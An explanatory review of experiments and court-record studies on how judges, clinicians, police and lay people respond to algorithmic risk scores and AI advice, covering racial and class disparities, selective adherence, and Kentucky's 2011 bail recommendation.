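A framing effect could create a gap in decisions even if it were the same size for everyone. Suppose a judge puts defendant A's risk at 32% and defendant B's at 38%, and detains people above 40%, so both go free. If the judge instead sees the scores written as frequencies and both estimates rise by 4 points, A is at 36% and B at 42%, and the judge detains only B. Wording could also widen the gap by raising the judge's estimate for B more than for A. An experiment has to vary both the wording and the group to find either effect. Zottola and colleagues did this for bail, and Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact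 of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, did it for mental health emergencies.

Adam and colleagues recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 lay people through social media and university email lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. For each participant, the researchers randomly chose whether to describe each man as white or African-American and whether to mention that he was Muslim.

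Some participants had no AI advice, and the others had advice from one of two versions of GPT-2, an early language model. The unbiased version was equally likely to suggest police help for every group. The researchers had trained the biased version, with only 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest police help much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

The advice also came in two styles. Some participants read an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag stating that the model had identified a risk of violence. When the model's output favoured medical help, participants who received instructions read a recommendation to send it, and the others saw no flag.

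The table gives the odds of calling the police for African-American men relative to white men, and for Muslim men relative to men whose religion the summary did not mention. A figure of 1 means equal odds.

| Participants | Man described as | No advice | Unbiased instruction | Biased instruction | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | African-American | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.54 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
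| Clinicians | Muslim | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Lay people | African-American | 1.10 | 0.89 | 1.55 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| Lay people | Muslim | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.72 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Only the four odds ratios for biased instructions differ significantly from 1. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. The corresponding figure for lay people was almost identical, so clinical experience did not visibly reduce the disparity.

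People followed the biased model's instructions much more than its flags. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were 2.82 times as high with an instruction to call as without one. A flag had no detectable effect (odds ratio 0.87). For lay people, the odds ratios were 3.82 for instructions and 0.99 for flags.

The evidence that flags prevent disparities is weaker. For clinicians' decisions about African-American men, the 95% confidence interval is 1.06 to 2.25 with a biased instruction and 0.76 to 1.65 with a biased flag. These ranges overlap so much that the difference between the two styles could be due to chance. The difference is clearer for Muslim men in both samples.

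The biased model in this experiment gave different advice about different groups, and participants repeated that difference in their decisions when the advice was an instruction. This is a different problem from reading equal scores unequally, and it is closer to automation bias than to selective adherence. If participants had been more willing to follow advice to call the police when the man was black, a gap might also have appeared with the unbiased instructions, but none did.

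Weaker wording reduces the effect of good advice. The unbiased model's instructions multiplied clinicians' odds of calling the police by 2.74, while its flags multiplied them by 1.57. The flags had no clear effect on lay people. Participants in this experiment showed no bias without advice, so ignoring a biased model protected them from its bias. If an official is already biased, a flag that is easy to ignore would leave more of that bias in place.

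Adam and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have hidden or corrected a bias because the summaries stated race and religion. A name, an accent or a photograph might have produced a gap even without advice. The decision was also hypothetical, and no participant faced public criticism if a man to whom they had sent medical help turned violent.

The bail experiment described the person charged as black in half the cases and white in the other half. Zottola and colleagues found that court staff were more likely to recommend conditions for a high-risk person than for a low-risk one, but only if the person was white. Wording and format did not change recommendations for either group.

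This pattern is consistent with staff giving the score less weight for black defendants, but it doesn't by itself show which group they treated more harshly. Staff may have imposed conditions on low-risk black defendants almost as often as on high-risk ones, denying the low-risk defendants the benefit of their score. Or they may have been lenient, releasing high-risk black defendants without conditions about as often as low-risk ones.

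## Experiments that vary the group: lay people, judges and civil servants

Zottola and colleagues found that court staff distinguished between high and low risk only when the person charged was white. Every participant received a risk level, so the experiment didn't measure what staff would have recommended without one. Other experiments have included judgements both with and without a score.

### How far a score moves an estimate

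In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) compared people who saw a score with people who did not. They first built a tool from the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom American courts had released before trial. Of these defendants, 29.8% missed court or were arrested again. The tool estimated the chance of either outcome from age, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and earlier missed court dates. It was calibrated, and its accuracy of 0.67 was similar to that of tools in use.

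The participants were 554 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read short profiles of 25 real defendants, drawn at random from a pool of 500, and estimated, in steps of 10 percentage points, the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The profiles gave the five facts that the tool used, plus the defendant's race and sex. About 300 participants also saw the tool's score. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly.

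Because people with and without the score judged the same 500 defendants, Green and Chen could calculate the score's influence on the estimates for each defendant:

I = (t − c) / (r − c)

In this formula, t is the average estimate among participants who saw the score, c is the average among those who did not, and r is the score itself. An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. Influence corresponds to the weight w in the simple model of a judge's decision, with c standing in for the prior.

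The score's average influence was 0.61. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was almost the same for black and white defendants. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants (p = 0.02).

Suppose a black and a white defendant both have an unaided estimate of 30% and a score of 50%. The estimate for the black defendant rises by 0.68 × 20 points, to 43.6%, and the estimate for the white defendant rises by 0.54 × 20 points, to 40.8%. A judge who detains people above 42% would detain only the black defendant. This is what selective adherence would look like if people found bad news more believable about black defendants but good news equally believable about everyone.

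The difference was smaller in the experiment than in this example, because scores that exceeded the unaided estimate did so by an average of 11 points rather than 20. Seeing a higher score raised estimates by 7.5 points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white ones, a gap of 1.2 points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Green and Chen found a significant difference (p = 0.003) when they treated each estimate as independent evidence, but this probably overstates the certainty, because the data contain many estimates of the same defendant and many by the same participant.

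The influence measure is very sensitive to small changes in people's answers when the score is close to the unaided estimate, because it divides by the distance between the two. If the score is 10 points above the unaided estimate, moving the average answer by one point changes the influence by 0.1. Green and Chen left out 112 defendants for whom the distance was under 5 points. Among the rest, the racial difference in influence appeared only where the score was about 10 points higher than the unaided estimate. The result is suggestive, but a repeat of the experiment could well produce a rather different number.

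Seeing the score made people more accurate. With 50% as the cut-off for predicting failure, their false positive rate was 17.7% without the score and 14.8% with it, compared with 10.1% for the tool alone. Although the score influenced predictions unequally for black and white defendants, it moved people about 39% of the way from their unaided error rate to the tool's for both groups. Participants who saw the score still had a much higher false positive rate for black defendants (18.3%) than for white ones (9.0%).

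Participants were bad at judging when to rely on the tool. Those who felt more confident in their predictions tended to do worse, and participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were not significantly related to how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw. These results count against the argument that officials can safely use a flawed score because they will notice when it is wrong.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to judges. Judges know more about pretrial risk than online workers do, and Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges believed that a statistical tool could predict better than they could, so a score might influence them less. But a judge often sees the defendant's face and name, which could make race more prominent than it is as a word in a profile. The participants also spent only about 20 minutes on the task, and their decisions did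 not send anyone to jail. Green and Chen's later summary, *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), describes such experiments as a way to diagnose problems that might arise in practice, but "no substitute for in situ evaluations".

### Race or criminal record?

Green and Chen also found that participants who saw the score went above it in 30.0% of their estimates for black defendants and 22.0% of those for white defendants. They went below it in 29.2% of estimates for black defendants and 37.2% of those for white defendants, and matched it equally often for both groups. On average, their estimates were 2.4 points above the score for black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants.

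The profiles described real people, and the black defendants had more prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates on average, so these figures alone don't show prejudice. Because the profiles differed in more than race, Green and Chen used a statistical model to separate race from the other facts. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants who were younger, had a violent charge, had a longer record or had missed court before. Once the model accounted for these facts, race had no significant effect on departures from the score.

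The risk score already included every one of those facts, so this looks like double counting. The result is still worse for black defendants as a group. But double counting and prejudice need different remedies, and hiding a defendant's race would do little to prevent double counting.

Race did remain significant in the model of influence. When the score was higher than a participant's unaided estimate, it had more influence on estimates for black defendants, people with a violent charge and people with more convictions. The evidence in this experiment that participants responded to race itself therefore comes from influence, the less stable of the two measures.

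Other researchers have tested the effect of race by showing it to some participants and hiding it from others. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave online workers short profiles of defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data and asked them to predict whether each defendant would commit a crime within two years. Stating the defendant's race did not significantly change the accuracy or fairness of the predictions. Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Do I Look Like a Criminal*, repeated the version without race and got very similar results. They then tested whether race would matter more if it were more noticeable.

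In their first new experiment, 1,600 workers each judged 50 defendants. Some saw a race label, some saw a photograph of a person matching the defendant's age, race and sex, some saw both, and some saw neither. Workers predicted a new crime for 54.7% of defendants when they saw neither, and the figure hardly changed when they saw only the label or only the photograph. With both, it fell to 53.1%. The fall was concentrated in female workers' predictions about black defendants, which dropped from 63.3% to 59.2%.

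To avoid comparing different people, the second experiment had another 1,600 workers judge each of 20 profiles three times, once with the defendant presented as black, once as white and once with no race given, in a mixed order that made the repetition hard to notice. They predicted a new crime 54.0% of the time when the defendant was black and 55.0% when the defendant was white. This difference was statistically significant but tiny, and it favoured black defendants. When the profile showed no race, the figure was 53.4%.

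Mallari and colleagues suggest that photographs may have a humanising effect. Workers may also have guessed that the researchers were interested in race and compensated for possible bias, much as Rachlinski and colleagues thought some judges did when a case stated the defendant's race. Either way, the second experiment gives no sign that online workers expect more crime from a black defendant than from an otherwise identical white one. The clinicians in Adam and colleagues' study also showed no racial gap before they received AI advice.

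None of Mallari and colleagues' participants saw a risk score, so these results show how people estimate risk on their own, not how much weight they give to an algorithm. They do help explain why errors are unequal. In the repeat of the version that left out race, workers wrongly predicted a new crime for 45.3% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 36.1% of the white ones. The workers were responding to charges and criminal records, which differed between the groups. A court that removed race from its files could still expect a similar gap.

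### Making a judgement before seeing the score

If people count the same facts twice or find some scores more believable than others, the way they receive the score might make a difference. Later in 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested five ways of presenting it. In the bail part of the experiment, 1,156 online participants each judged 40 defendants. One group saw no score, and the others had one of these arrangements:

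- the score alone, next to the profile
- an answer form already filled in with the score, which participants could change
- the profile first, then the score after participants had made an estimate, with a chance to revise it
- the score with a list of the facts that had pushed it up or down
- the score, followed after each estimate by what the defendant had actually done

With the score alone, the racial difference was much larger than in the earlier experiment. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, its influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones, a gap of 0.38 compared with 0.14 before. It is reassuring that the direction was the same, but the gap changed a lot between two similar experiments by the same researchers, which is another reason not to rely heavily on any single figure.

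When participants made their own estimate first, the gap in influence was only 0.07, or 81.5% smaller. That percentage may overstate the improvement, because Green and Chen measured influence differently for this arrangement. They compared each person's final estimate with that person's own first estimate, whereas for the other arrangements they had to use the average estimate of people who never saw a score. The improvement still looks real, because the gap also shrank on the other measure, which they calculated in the same way throughout. With the score alone, departures from it were 2.3 points higher for black defendants than for white ones. With an estimate first, the difference was 0.6 points and no longer quite significant (p = 0.053).

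The estimate-first arrangement also provides the most direct evidence of unequal weighting, because it records the same person's view of the same defendant before and after the score. The remaining gap of 0.07, for scores higher than the first estimate, was statistically significant. For someone who first said 30% and then saw a score of 50%, it would be 1.4 percentage points. Scores lower than the first estimate had slightly more influence for white defendants (a difference of 0.05). Both gaps worked against black defendants, though neither would change many decisions unless a lot of people were close to the threshold.

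Asking for an estimate first also gave the most accurate results of the five arrangements. A court could easily adopt the same order by having the judge note a provisional view before opening the risk report. The experiments that McLaughlin and Spiess cite suggest that a judge who begins with a biased estimate may hold on to it. The online participants did not become more biased under this arrangement, but they had no reputation or earlier ruling to defend.

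The two arrangements that gave participants more information were less successful. Green and Chen hoped that listing the facts behind a score would stop people from counting those facts twice, but racial gaps remained. Telling participants what each defendant had done produced the largest racial gap of any arrangement, with estimates averaging 1.3 points above the score for black defendants and 2.8 points below it for white ones. After the first case, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%, as though a good forecast had to be certain, and they followed the score less often.

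Black defendants did worse than white defendants under all five arrangements. When the score was higher, the difference in its influence was statistically significant in three of them: the score alone, the estimate first, and the score followed by the outcome.

### Giving risk more weight in the decision

A judge deciding on bail has to weigh the defendant's risk against the defendant's liberty and the harm that jail can do to a job or a family. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing a risk score changes how people balance these considerations as well as how they estimate the risk.

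The experiment had 2,140 online participants, of whom 1,040 considered bail and the rest government loans for home improvements. Some of the bail participants estimated each defendant's risk, and others decided whether to release or detain them. Only some people in each group saw the score. Green and Chen could not ask the same people for both an estimate and a decision, because asking about risk would have drawn attention to it. Instead, they used the average answer from those making estimates as the "perceived risk" for those making decisions.

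Each additional 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Even when perceived risk was the same, participants who saw the score were less likely to detain someone they considered low risk and more likely to detain someone they considered high risk. The chance of detention fell by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30% and rose by 8.7 points at 60%, so the difference in the chance of detention between two such defendants grew by 15 points.

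This can widen a racial gap even if people treat defendants with the same perceived risk identically. In the experiment, perceived risk was higher on average for black defendants, so a stronger response to risk worked against them as a group. The overall detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%, but white defendants benefited more. Green and Chen report a gap between black and white defendants of 8.8 points without the score and 10.4 points with it. The gap calculated from their averages for individual defendants grew less, from 9.0 to 9.6 points.

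The researchers simulated decisions in which the score changed people's estimates of risk but not how they acted on them. The racial gap in detention was 5.6 points in that simulation and 7.5 points when the score changed both, so the change in how people acted on their estimates added about two points.

Whether that change is a fault depends on what one thinks bail decisions are for. A supporter of risk-based bail might welcome it, since low-risk defendants went free more often and the decisions matched defendants' later behaviour slightly better. Green and Chen object that how to balance risk against liberty is a question of public policy, and that a tool introduced to improve predictions should not quietly change that balance. Their participants didn't seem to notice the shift. Those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, yet risk had a stronger effect on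 their decisions.

The loan results also show estimates changing without a matching change in decisions. Seeing a score reduced the average perceived risk that an applicant would default from 38.5% to 24.3%. If participants had treated risk as before, they should have approved many more loans, but the rejection rate barely changed, from 22.1% to 23.1%. They had become less willing to lend at a given level of perceived risk.

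The bail result has another possible explanation. Individuals disagree about risk, and the people making decisions never stated their own estimates. If the score brought those estimates closer together, decisions would follow the group average more closely even if nobody gave risk more weight. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related explanation, that the score made people more confident in their estimates.

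### Judges sentencing a poor and an affluent defendant

The most striking result from an experiment with judges concerns class rather than race. In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to choose probation, jail or prison for a man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four versions of the case, in which the man was either relatively poor or relatively affluent and the file either included risk information or left it out. The versions were otherwise identical, and the risk information, when included, always put him at moderate to high risk.

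The poor defendant was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and the affluent one was a computer technician with a degree. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the probability that judges would send each of them to jail or prison:

| Risk information | Poor defendant | Affluent defendant |
|---|---|---|
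| Not in the file | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| In the file | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Without risk information, judges were about 14 percentage points less likely to incarcerate the poor man than the other man, but with it they were about 17 points more likely to. The same information raised the poor man's chance of incarceration by 15 points and lowered the other man's by the same amount.

These changes almost exactly cancel out. If half of a court's defendants were poor and half affluent, the overall incarceration rate would be about 53% with or without risk information. An evaluator who looked only at this rate would conclude that the tool had no effect.

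Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal by the fact that a judge at sentencing considers both blame and future risk. Poverty can make a person seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another. A judge thinking mainly about blame may see the labourer's hard life as a reason for leniency and feel that the technician had no excuse. Risk information turns the judge's attention to future crime, and the same hard life then becomes a reason for concern. If this is right, the effect should be weaker in bail hearings, because blame is not supposed to matter there and the judge is already thinking about risk.

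The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it recorded only the judges' sentencing decisions. Green and Chen point out that the risk information may have made judges care more about risk, as Skeem and colleagues propose, or changed how risky they thought each man was. For example, a judge might have expected the technician to be a much higher risk than the file indicated, or thought the score too low for someone with no steady work.

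Education and employment can help to predict reoffending, but they would justify rating the labourer as riskier than the other man, who had the same risk information, only if the tool had left them out. The COMPAS questionnaire covers both, so a judge who raised the labourer's risk again because of them would be counting them twice. A difference in risk also wouldn't explain why the judges had been more lenient toward the labourer before they saw any risk information, unless they were giving risk little weight at that point.

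Skeem and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment may overestimate the effect, because they deliberately chose a borderline case in which either probation or incarceration was possible, and personal attitudes have the most influence in such cases. They also acknowledge that a drug offence may evoke stereotypes of poverty more than other crimes do, and that judges in a real courtroom have a fuller file and meet the people involved. The result may not apply to low-risk defendants.

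The researchers did not predict this reversal. They had tentatively expected class to affect sentences, but not to change the effect of risk information. About 85 judges read each version, so any one of the four percentages could easily be off by 10 points, but the reversal is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. It also held after adjusting for the judges' sex, race, politics and jurisdiction. Still, this is an unexpected result from one case, and it needs to be tested with other offences and levels of risk. Nor does it show how a defendant's race would affect judges' use of risk information. Many Americans associate race with class, but these judges read about a labourer and a technician, and stereotypes about black defendants may affect judgements of blame differently.

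### Advice that fits what people already think

Confirmation bias is a simpler explanation for unequal readings. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, tested for it in 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to send a unit to intercept the fleeing offender. A mock AI system recommended one of the two places. Some recommendations matched the officers' professional intuition and others did not, and some came with an explanation.

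Officers trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to follow it, when it matched their own judgement. Explanations had no effect on trust. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers may catch a system's mistakes, but that a fair system is unlikely to change a biased officer's decision.

Trusting advice more when it agrees with you can be reasonable. Suppose an officer and a system each pick the better of two locations 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, they are right about 84% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the officer loses no accuracy by ignoring the system. But if the system is right 90% of the time and the officer 60%, the system is right in about 86% of their disagreements, and an officer who still ignores it will make many avoidable errors. Researchers therefore need to know how reliable the officer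 and the system are before they can call this habit a bias.

The experiment was about escape routes rather than people, so it did not test whether officers' intuitions rested on stereotypes. If an officer's intuition does rest on a stereotype, the same habit could make the officer feel that the tool had confirmed it.

More recent studies of other professionals have had similar results. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted AI recommendations on triage, the sorting of patients by need, more readily when the recommendations agreed with their own judgement. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports an experiment on predictive policing with retired police officers and lay people. Explanations that combined text and graphics increased the officers' trust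 in the system but did not improve their decisions, and no type of explanation helped people trust the system to the right degree.

The public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc linked this habit to group stereotypes in a series of Dutch experiments. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, so there was no evidence of automation bias.

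A second experiment repeated that result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is a clear case of selective adherence, since the advice was the same and only the teacher's background differed. The researchers found no significant difference between algorithmic and human advice, which suggests that a court would not solve the problem by replacing a risk score with a probation officer's opinion.

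When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with Dutch civil servants, they again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. The study took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using an algorithm that discriminated against people of foreign origin. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Alternatively, civil servants may always be less prone to selective adherence than the general public. Repeating the study in a country without such a scandal, or in the Netherlands after memory of the scandal has faded, would help distinguish these explanations.

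## Bail records: Kentucky and the study of overrides

Unlike these experiments, court records show what judges do when a real person may go to jail and a bad release may end up in the news. Researchers who use records can't choose which judges see a score, so they look for times when a court system changed only one part of the process. The best-studied example is Kentucky, where in 2011 the legislature attached a recommendation to a risk score that judges could already see.

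### The 2011 law

Judges in Kentucky usually set bail by phone. Within 24 hours of a person's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer calls a judge and describes the person and the alleged offence, and the judge decides in a few minutes. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes the tool that officers used at the time, a list of 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added seven points, while a past misdemeanour conviction and the lack of a verified local address added two each. Officers labelled totals of 0 to 5 low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and told the judge the label but not the total.

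House Bill 463 took effect on June 8, 2011. It made Kentucky one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment before trial, according to The Intercept (2020). It also introduced a recommendation against money bail for anyone labeled low or moderate risk (a score from 0 to 13). High-risk cases had no recommendation, and the scoring did not change. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

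The legislature chose a cut-off meant to release many more people. About 90% of cases had a low or moderate label, but before the law, judges had set non-monetary bail in only 32% of cases. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered only scores below 4, rather than all scores below 14.

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson was the first to study the results, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little, then fell back as judges returned to their old habits. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by 2016. A later report, the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, found money bail in nearly 60% of cases.

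A big change in bail can produce a small change in how many defendants are released, because many of them pay bail when it is set. If a judge waives a $500 bail for someone who would have paid it, that person keeps the $500 but the number of people in jail stays the same.

### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, asked whether the recommendation itself changed decisions, separately from the prediction behind it. Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, so nobody can tell which one judges are responding to, but Kentucky introduced the score first.

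Albright used more than 130,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period when the scoring was constant. House Bill 463 also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. A change in who was arrested could look like a change in judges' behaviour, so she left those offences out.

The study first compared cases before and after the law. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the rate of lenient bail, meaning bail without money, rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. High-risk defendants had no new recommendation, and their rate did not rise similarly. If something else, such as crowded jails, had made judges more lenient in June 2011, it should have affected both groups.

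But high-risk defendants differ from the rest in many ways, so in the second step Albright compared people on either side of the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points and one with 14 pose nearly the same risk, but after the law only the first had a recommendation for lenient bail. That comparison isn't enough by itself, because the two also had different labels, and people just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright measured the gap at the cut-off before and after the law and subtracted one from the other.

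The table gives the gap in lenient bail between defendants just below and just above each cut-off, in percentage points.

| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Only 16% of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail, so a rise of 6.2 points is an increase of about 40%.

The third step considered whether some of the 6.2 points came from judges hearing the risk label for the first time. Before the law, officers could tell the judge the label but did not have to; afterwards they had to. People on either side of the cut-off between low and moderate risk had the same recommendation, so any gap between them must come from the label. The gap before the law was 80% as large as the gap after it (7.9 divided by 9.9), which suggests that judges were already using the label in about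 80% of cases.

If the label was new in the other 20% of cases, the effect of the recommendation alone is

recommendation effect = 6.2 − 0.20 × label effect

Albright did not know the size of the label effect at the upper cut-off, but it could not be more than 8.1 points, because a larger effect would have made the gap before the law more than 6.5 points. The recommendation therefore raised the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or roughly 30 to 40%, for defendants near the cut-off.

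The lower figure depends heavily on the 80% estimate, which comes from less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had been using the label in only half of cases, then by the same arithmetic the recommendation effect could be anywhere from about zero to 6.2 points.

A separate check makes a zero effect unlikely. Albright looked at people charged with a misdemeanour who had no points on the risk score. A judge who had just heard that the defendant had no record would have learned little from the label "low risk". The share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

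### Why judges followed it

Most Kentucky judges already knew the risk label, so the recommendation should have had little effect if it mattered only as information about risk. Albright attributes its effect to blame. Without a recommendation, a judge who releases someone takes all the blame if that person commits a crime, but after the law the judge could shift some of it to the legislature.

In the threshold formula of McLaughlin and Spiess, this would reduce the judge's penalty for a failed release. Suppose the penalty is 2 for an unnecessary detention and 3 for a failed release, so the judge detains above a risk of 40%. If the judge receives less blame because of the recommendation, and the penalty for a failed release falls to 2, the threshold rises to 50% and the judge releases more people without changing any estimate of risk.

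The records fit this account better than the idea that recommendations only give judges information, but they are also consistent with reasons other than blame. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought the legislature had the right to decide how much risk the state should accept. Others may have found it easier to go along than to give even a short reason for refusing. Albright's direct evidence on blame is anecdotal, such as reports that New York judges told courtrooms the law had forced them to release people. The abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website now describes the mechanism more loosely, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

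### The same recommendation for black and white defendants

In an earlier draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) also compared the law's effects by race. Before the law, judges set lenient bail for 31.2% of white and 29.8% of black defendants with low or moderate scores. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for black defendants.

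Different scores explain only part of the gap. Black defendants had higher scores on average (6.4 compared with 5.3), so more of them fell above the cut-off. If judges had followed the recommendation in every case and required money from everyone else, black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to get lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so judges' departures from the tool added 6 points. The gap appeared at almost every score that carried the recommendation, while high-risk black and white defendants continued to fare about equally.

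Selective adherence would produce a gap that opens when officials start receiving advice, but such a gap can also arise when no judge treats black and white defendants differently. Suppose one county has 950 white and 50 black defendants, and its judge responds to the recommendation by raising the rate of lenient bail by 18 percentage points for both groups. Another county has 650 white and 350 black defendants, and its judge raises the rate by 6 points for both groups. Across the two counties, the rate rises by 13.1 points for white defendants and 7.5 points for black defendants.

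Most of the Kentucky gap seems to have arisen this way. Albright's statewide estimate of the racial difference in the law's effect was 8.0 points. It fell to 1.7 points when she compared defendants who had the same judge, and to 2.4 points when she compared defendants in the same county. Neither smaller figure was statistically significant. Stevenson had reached a similar conclusion about release from jail, where the change in racial disparity disappeared once she allowed for different trends in different courts.

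The margin of error around the 1.7 points extends from a difference of more than 8 points against black defendants to one of 5 points in their favour, so these estimates do not prove that individual judges were even-handed.

*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright 2019) had earlier found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same label. This is closer to an unequal reading of a score than anything in the later draft. Both results could be right, because the 1.7-point estimate combines low- and moderate-risk cases. A moderate label covers every score from 6 to 13, which leaves a judge more room to rely on a prior belief. But Albright has not developed the 2019 paper further, and lists it among "resting papers" in a December 2025 CV.

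It is also unclear why judges with more black defendants responded less. Among the 114 judges who handled nearly all the low- and moderate-risk cases, those whose share of black defendants was 10 percentage points higher increased their use of lenient bail by about 4 points less. The relationship stayed about as strong when Albright controlled for the judges' race, sex and experience, whether they had faced an opponent in the last election, and how often the people they released had failed. It was no longer statistically significant once she added the county's population and whether it was rural, so race is hard to separate from the difference between urban and rural courts.

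Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places may expect a recommendation to protect them less from public anger. If so, a judge might reject the recommendation for everyone because of the defendants' racial makeup. Comparing black and white defendants within that judge's court would show equal treatment, even though race had influenced the judge's policy. Training judges to treat similar defendants alike would not reduce such a gap. A state would have to persuade judges in more diverse counties to use the recommendation as often as judges elsewhere do.

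The April 2025 version of the paper leaves out the racial analysis. It also revises the main estimate, which in the 2024 draft was an increase of about 50% for cases near the cut-off. The racial figures therefore come from a superseded draft and deserve less confidence than the finding that recommendations change decisions.

### Are overrides any good?

Unequal overrides would be easier to defend if judges usually knew something that the tool did not account for. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges there receive two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation based on both. They also see facts that the algorithm leaves out, including the defendant's race, sex and address, and a detailed description of the charges.

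Judges might override a recommendation because they tolerate less risk than the people who designed it, or because they disagree about who is risky. Only the second reason tests a judge's skill at prediction, so Angelova and colleagues isolated it by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 70% of defendants, they compare the failure rate in that group with the rate among the 70% who have the lowest risk scores. A strict judge who ranks people as the algorithm does will have the same failure rate as the algorithm, while a judge with useful extra information will have a lower one.

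Comparing the judges with the algorithm is difficult because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is 98% if none of those people would have failed and zero if all of them would have.

The researchers narrowed this range by comparing strict and lenient judges, who receive similar defendants because the city assigns cases almost at random. Suppose that, among people below a certain score, 12% fail when a judge releases 80% of them and 13% fail when a judge releases 90%. Extending a line through these two points suggests that 14% would fail if a judge released everyone. The method depends on the line continuing beyond the data, but the researchers got similar results with several ways of drawing it.

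About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates or arrests among the people they released by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The roughly 10% of judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also beat it on fairness.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, for similar defendants and at similar scores, so a court would learn little about which judges were weak by counting overrides. The two groups also had similar politics and experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

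The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors flagged by pretrial officers, which predict more. They also set money bail more often, while the more accurate judges more often required addiction treatment or mental health counselling. In a survey about money bail, the more accurate judges attached much more importance to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, and the less accurate judges to demographic factors such as race.

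The survey answer is striking because few judges would want to admit it, but it is about what matters in general. It does not show that these judges treated black and white defendants differently when they had the same score. The research also found that judges underperformed the algorithm by similar amounts across racial groups, so race cannot be the whole reason for their errors.

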